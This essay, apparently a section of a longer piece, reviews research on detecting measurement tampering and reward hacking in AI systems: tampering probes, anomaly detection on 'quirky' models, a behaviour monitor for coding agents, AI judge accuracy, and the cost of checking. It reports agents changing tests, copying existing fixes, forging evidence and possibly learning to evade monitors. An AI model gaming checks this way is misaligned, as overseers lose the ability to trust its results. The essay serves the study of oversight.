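The first technique treats disagreement between measurements as a sign of botched tampering. If the shine and printed name indicate that a diamond is in the vault but the hardness doesn't, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The hope is that successful tampering looks similar to botched tampering inside the model. Dirtiness probing relies on fakes differing from the trusted programs even more than real positives do.

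For comparison, the researchers trained a detector on the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. Its score sets a ceiling for the other techniques. The researchers write in one place that no technique comes close to this ceiling and in another that four do. Since no score can exceed 1, the best technique is at most 0.07 below the ceiling.

Whether that is good enough depends on the developer's cut-off for rejecting a result. Roger and colleagues used only unlabelled data to set a cut-off meant to let 5 percent of fakes through, and 3.8 percent got through. But a strict cut-off also rejects real successes. If the scores of real and fake results follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 0.93 and lets 5 percent of fakes through will reject about a third of the real successes.

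We can apply this to the earlier example of an AI system that attempts a task 1,000 times:

| Task | Passes before the detector | Share real | Passes after the detector | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 real, 20 fake | 71% | 34 real, 1 fake | 97% |
| Harder | 5 real, 20 fake | 20% | 3.4 real, 1 fake | 77% |
| Impossible | 0 real, 20 fake | 0% | 0 real, 1 fake | 0% |

Even an imperfect detector can therefore make a good reading much more informative. But the table applies only if nobody selected the fakes for their ability to get past the detector. If each fake has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, a system that tries 20 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. The experiments used fixed programs, so they don't show what happens when a system learns to evade detection.

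It is also unclear what the detectors had learned. They did about as well on kinds of action left out of training, which is encouraging. But the scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters. This suggests the model was mostly using patterns in these artificial programs, not what it already knew about Python. Exclusion fine-tuning worked about as well without one of its main components, so the researchers doubt their own explanation of why it works.

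### Less success with more realistic tasks

The three other datasets were harder:

| Dataset | Measurements | A fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | The AI forges the evidence | Probing for evidence does best, but is far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | Whether the edited text has three features | Other edits add similar features | Probing for evidence beats simple methods, but is well below the ceiling |
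| Programming problems | Whether a program passes its tests | The program is wrong but passes them all | Nothing beats the simplest methods |

In one of the programming problems, a function should add two numbers. A faulty version doubles the first number instead, but it passes because the tests check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Roger and colleagues consider the vault programs their least realistic dataset and the programming problems the closest to something developers will soon face. The techniques did best on the vault programs, where good results are the least informative about real use. One likely reason is that vault measurements rarely disagree unless something has tampered with them. By contrast, a program that passes three tests and fails two is probably just buggy, so a probe trained on such programs doesn't learn much about tampering. The models were also small and bad at predicting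 the test results, so stronger ones might do better.

The best technique learns from botched tampering attempts, and a system makes fewer of these as it gets better at tampering. The researchers suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a model to tamper in a safe setting.

They expect tampering detection to be most useful for tasks such as running a power plant, where most of the likely problems are concrete and can soon be measured. For instance, a system might buy and resell electricity instead of generating it. Detection would help less with research whose value people can recognise only once the whole problem is solved.

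Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested more detectors on a related problem. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors were given trusted examples of easy questions with names from the first group, and had to notice when a model used the faulty rule on hard questions.

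One detector that also had access to unlabelled test questions scored 0.94 on average for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. Many scores were close to chance on Llama's non-arithmetic questions. No detector worked for every model and task, and Johnston and colleagues think such methods may currently be useful only when the stakes are low.

More encouragingly, the same detector scored 0.93 for Mistral even on questions where both ways of answering give the same answer. A tampering detector has to work in such cases, because a real result and a forged one also look the same from outside. But the detector may have been responding to the kind of name in the prompt. An earlier version of the datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, and adding other names often made detection much harder.

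### Watching what a coding agent does

An agent that copies a solution has to get it from somewhere, so a log of its actions can reveal copying that isn't visible in the finished code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how researchers at Alibaba used such logs while training the model Qwen-Turbo to fix bugs in real software projects.

They had already made the training environment harder to exploit. They removed later versions of the code from each project's history, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. They then compared how often different kinds of suspicious behaviour went with passing the tests:

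| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the testing software or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Agents that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, perhaps because tampering no longer worked in this environment or because agents resorted to it after honest attempts had failed. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Agents that retrieved an existing solution passed more often than average, which makes sense because a copied fix usually works.

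The Qwen team therefore added a *behaviour monitor*, which checks each run's commands, network use and file changes for known warning signs, such as opening the page that contains the original fix, and lowers the reward when it finds one. An AI reviewer regularly examines recent runs for new tricks, and the team adds any that recur to the monitor's list.

These are the averages over three sets of bug-fixing tasks:

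| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the monitor flagged the run | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, and the monitor flagged nothing | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Without the monitor, more than 40 percent of the passes came from suspicious runs. As training without it continued, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of unflagged passes fell sharply. With the monitor, the overall pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so someone who looked only at the tests would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse.

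The team also uses an AI judge to remove badly designed tasks. In its summary, the team credits both measures with the improvement, but the table compares training with and without the monitor.

A "hacked" solution here is a pass that the monitor flagged, and the same monitor was used to penalise the model during training. The fall to 0.56 percent shows that the model learned to avoid behaviour the monitor flags. It may have done this by working honestly, by cheating in ways the monitor misses, or both. The increase in unflagged passes is ambiguous too, because it would include any cheats the monitor missed. An independent review of a random sample of unflagged passes would help to settle this. Some flagged runs may also have been innocent, because programmers have legitimate reasons to look at a project's history.

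### How accurate are AI judges?

The judge that removes bad tasks can read a project's files, run commands and inspect the tests. The Qwen team compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. *Precision* is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that match the annotators', and *recall* is the share of the annotators' positive verdicts that the judge also gives. With some worked examples and the correct solution to consult, the judge did as follows:

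| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction clear? | 100% | 83% |
| Do the tests match the instruction? | 76% | 87% |

About a quarter of its positive verdicts on the second question were therefore wrong. These figures are about task quality, so they don't measure how well a judge detects cheating.

For websites, the team first tried a judge that reads the code and looks at screenshots. It ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 means identical order. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. So a judge can rank models well on average and still be a poor guide to whether a particular website is good.

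Models trained against judges of this kind learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A judge that clicked through the website in a browser didn't reward the extra length, and training with it gave better results.

The hardest task was judging whole programs that agents had written from a description. The judge model had to choose the best of up to four versions, and the researchers checked its choice against the original project's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 70.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5 percent. The programs that Claude Opus 4.7 rated as passing had an average test score of only 0.615 out of 1.

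The team's own judge often read the code without running it. It sometimes fixed bugs before grading the program, or gave reasons to discount failed tests. More detailed instructions raised its accuracy from 57.9 to 67.4 percent, but an even more detailed set lowered it to 59.6 percent.

### Has checking become the harder part?

The Qwen team argues that producing a complex candidate solution is no longer difficult for coding agents and that checking one reliably is now harder, the reverse of the usual relationship.

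This compares producing a *candidate* solution with checking whether it is right. Even the model trained with the monitor failed about 39 percent of its bug-fixing tasks, so producing a correct solution is still hard for it. To show that checking is harder, the researchers would have to compare the resources needed to produce a correct solution with those needed to establish that it is correct.

Their experiments don't make that comparison. The closest measure is the number of steps the task judge takes, which averages between 24 and 37 depending on the version, but that judge assesses tasks, not solutions. The experiments do show that a fixed check stops working as the model it trains improves. Models found ways around the unit tests and the website judges, and the monitor needed regular updates. Developers therefore have to keep updating their checks, even if each check takes less effort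 than the work itself.

The argument also combines false readings with unclear goals, and the paper's examples include both:

| Case | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An agent weakens a test so that its code passes | The reading is false | Protecting the tests |
| An agent copies the original fix | The code may work, but the pass is misleading about the agent's ability | A record of the agent's actions |
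| The whole instruction is "do-while loop", but the tests also require an unrelated operator | Nobody said what they wanted | A better instruction |
| The task is to repair a failing import, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations | The tests measure the wrong thing | Different tests |

Vague instructions, such as "do-while loop", and irrelevant tests cause trouble even when the agent is honest. They can make checking very difficult, but they also make it difficult to produce what people want, so they aren't good evidence that checking is harder than producing.

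### What does a check cost?

It is easier to find figures for what AI work costs to produce than for what it costs to check. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research projects from start to finish, gives the time and money that each run takes. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert needs an hour to check a result and charges $100:

| Model and effort setting | Average time per run | Average cost per run | Cost of one expert check, in runs |
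|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1.73 hours | $26.91 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.79 hours | $5.33 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (xhigh) | 0.75 hours | $0.41 | 244 |

The expert does the same work in every row. Checking looks much harder in the last row only because producing the result is so cheap. Some of the reversal that the Qwen team describes could come about in this way, without checking getting any harder. (These are costs per run, and a run may not produce a correct result. If only one run in 100 from the cheapest model were correct, each correct result would cost $41.)

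As with the vault, the expert needn't check everything. Checking one run in ten at random would add $10 per run, which is less than half the average cost of a run with GPT-6 Astra but 24 times the cost of a run with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Automatic checks are usually cheaper, but they still take computation. A probe adds very little once the model has processed the text. A judge that decides what to click after each new screen uses much more, and the Qwen team considered this impractical for training. The team's website judge plans all its clicks in advance, which uses less computation but means it can't adjust when something unexpected happens.

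One of the team's experiments gives a rough idea of when a judge is worth using. The researchers trained a model on different selections from 19,050 examples of agents writing whole programs. Before this training, the model scored 11.4 on a programming benchmark.

| Training examples | Number | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Chosen by the judge | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All of them, with no judge | 19,050 | 24.8 |

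Training on the examples the judge selected worked better than training on a random selection of the same size, but training on all the examples worked slightly better still. Since the researchers had to produce every example before the judge could assess it, the judge saved training time but not the work of producing examples. It would be more valuable if training were expensive or if a bad example did serious harm.

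Users also check an agent's work without extra pay, because they want it to be right. In one study of senior engineers who used a coding assistant in their daily work, 20.0 percent of their messages after the opening request expressed dissatisfaction, 3.5 percent expressed approval, and the rest were neutral. Training on this feedback raised the pass rate on one internal benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 percent, compared with ordinary training on the same conversations. But users can only object to faults they notice, so a convincing fake would get a neutral or even positive response.

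### When the answer key is wrong

Writing an answer key can take a lot of expert time, and the expert may make mistakes. When a solver's answer doesn't match the key, either one may be wrong.

When a solver's answer differs from the answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the solver is strong. Suppose a key to 50 problems has four wrong answers. A weak solver gets half of the problems right, including two of those four. If none of its wrong answers match the key, its answers differ from the key on 27 problems, and it is right on only two of them. A strong solver that makes a single mistake, on a problem where the key is correct, differs from the key on five problems and is right on four. Without a recheck of those five, the strong solver would score 90 percent instead of 98.

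Software tests can be wrong in the same way. One task the Qwen team examined had a test that required a message to contain a typo, so a correct program would fail. The team found that badly designed tasks were much more common among those its model never solved. If every attempt at a task fails, the task may be very hard, or its test may be impossible to pass honestly. Such a test may also encourage agents to cheat, as with the impossible ExploitGym tasks.

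Rechecking the mismatches first makes sense, since there are few of them and they probably contain most of the key's errors. But this can only raise the solver's score. If the solver's answer and the key contain the same mistake, perhaps because both follow an error in a textbook, they match and nobody rechecks them. Finding such errors requires rechecking some of the matching answers too. If that means solving the problem again, each check could take an expert as long as writing that part of the key did.
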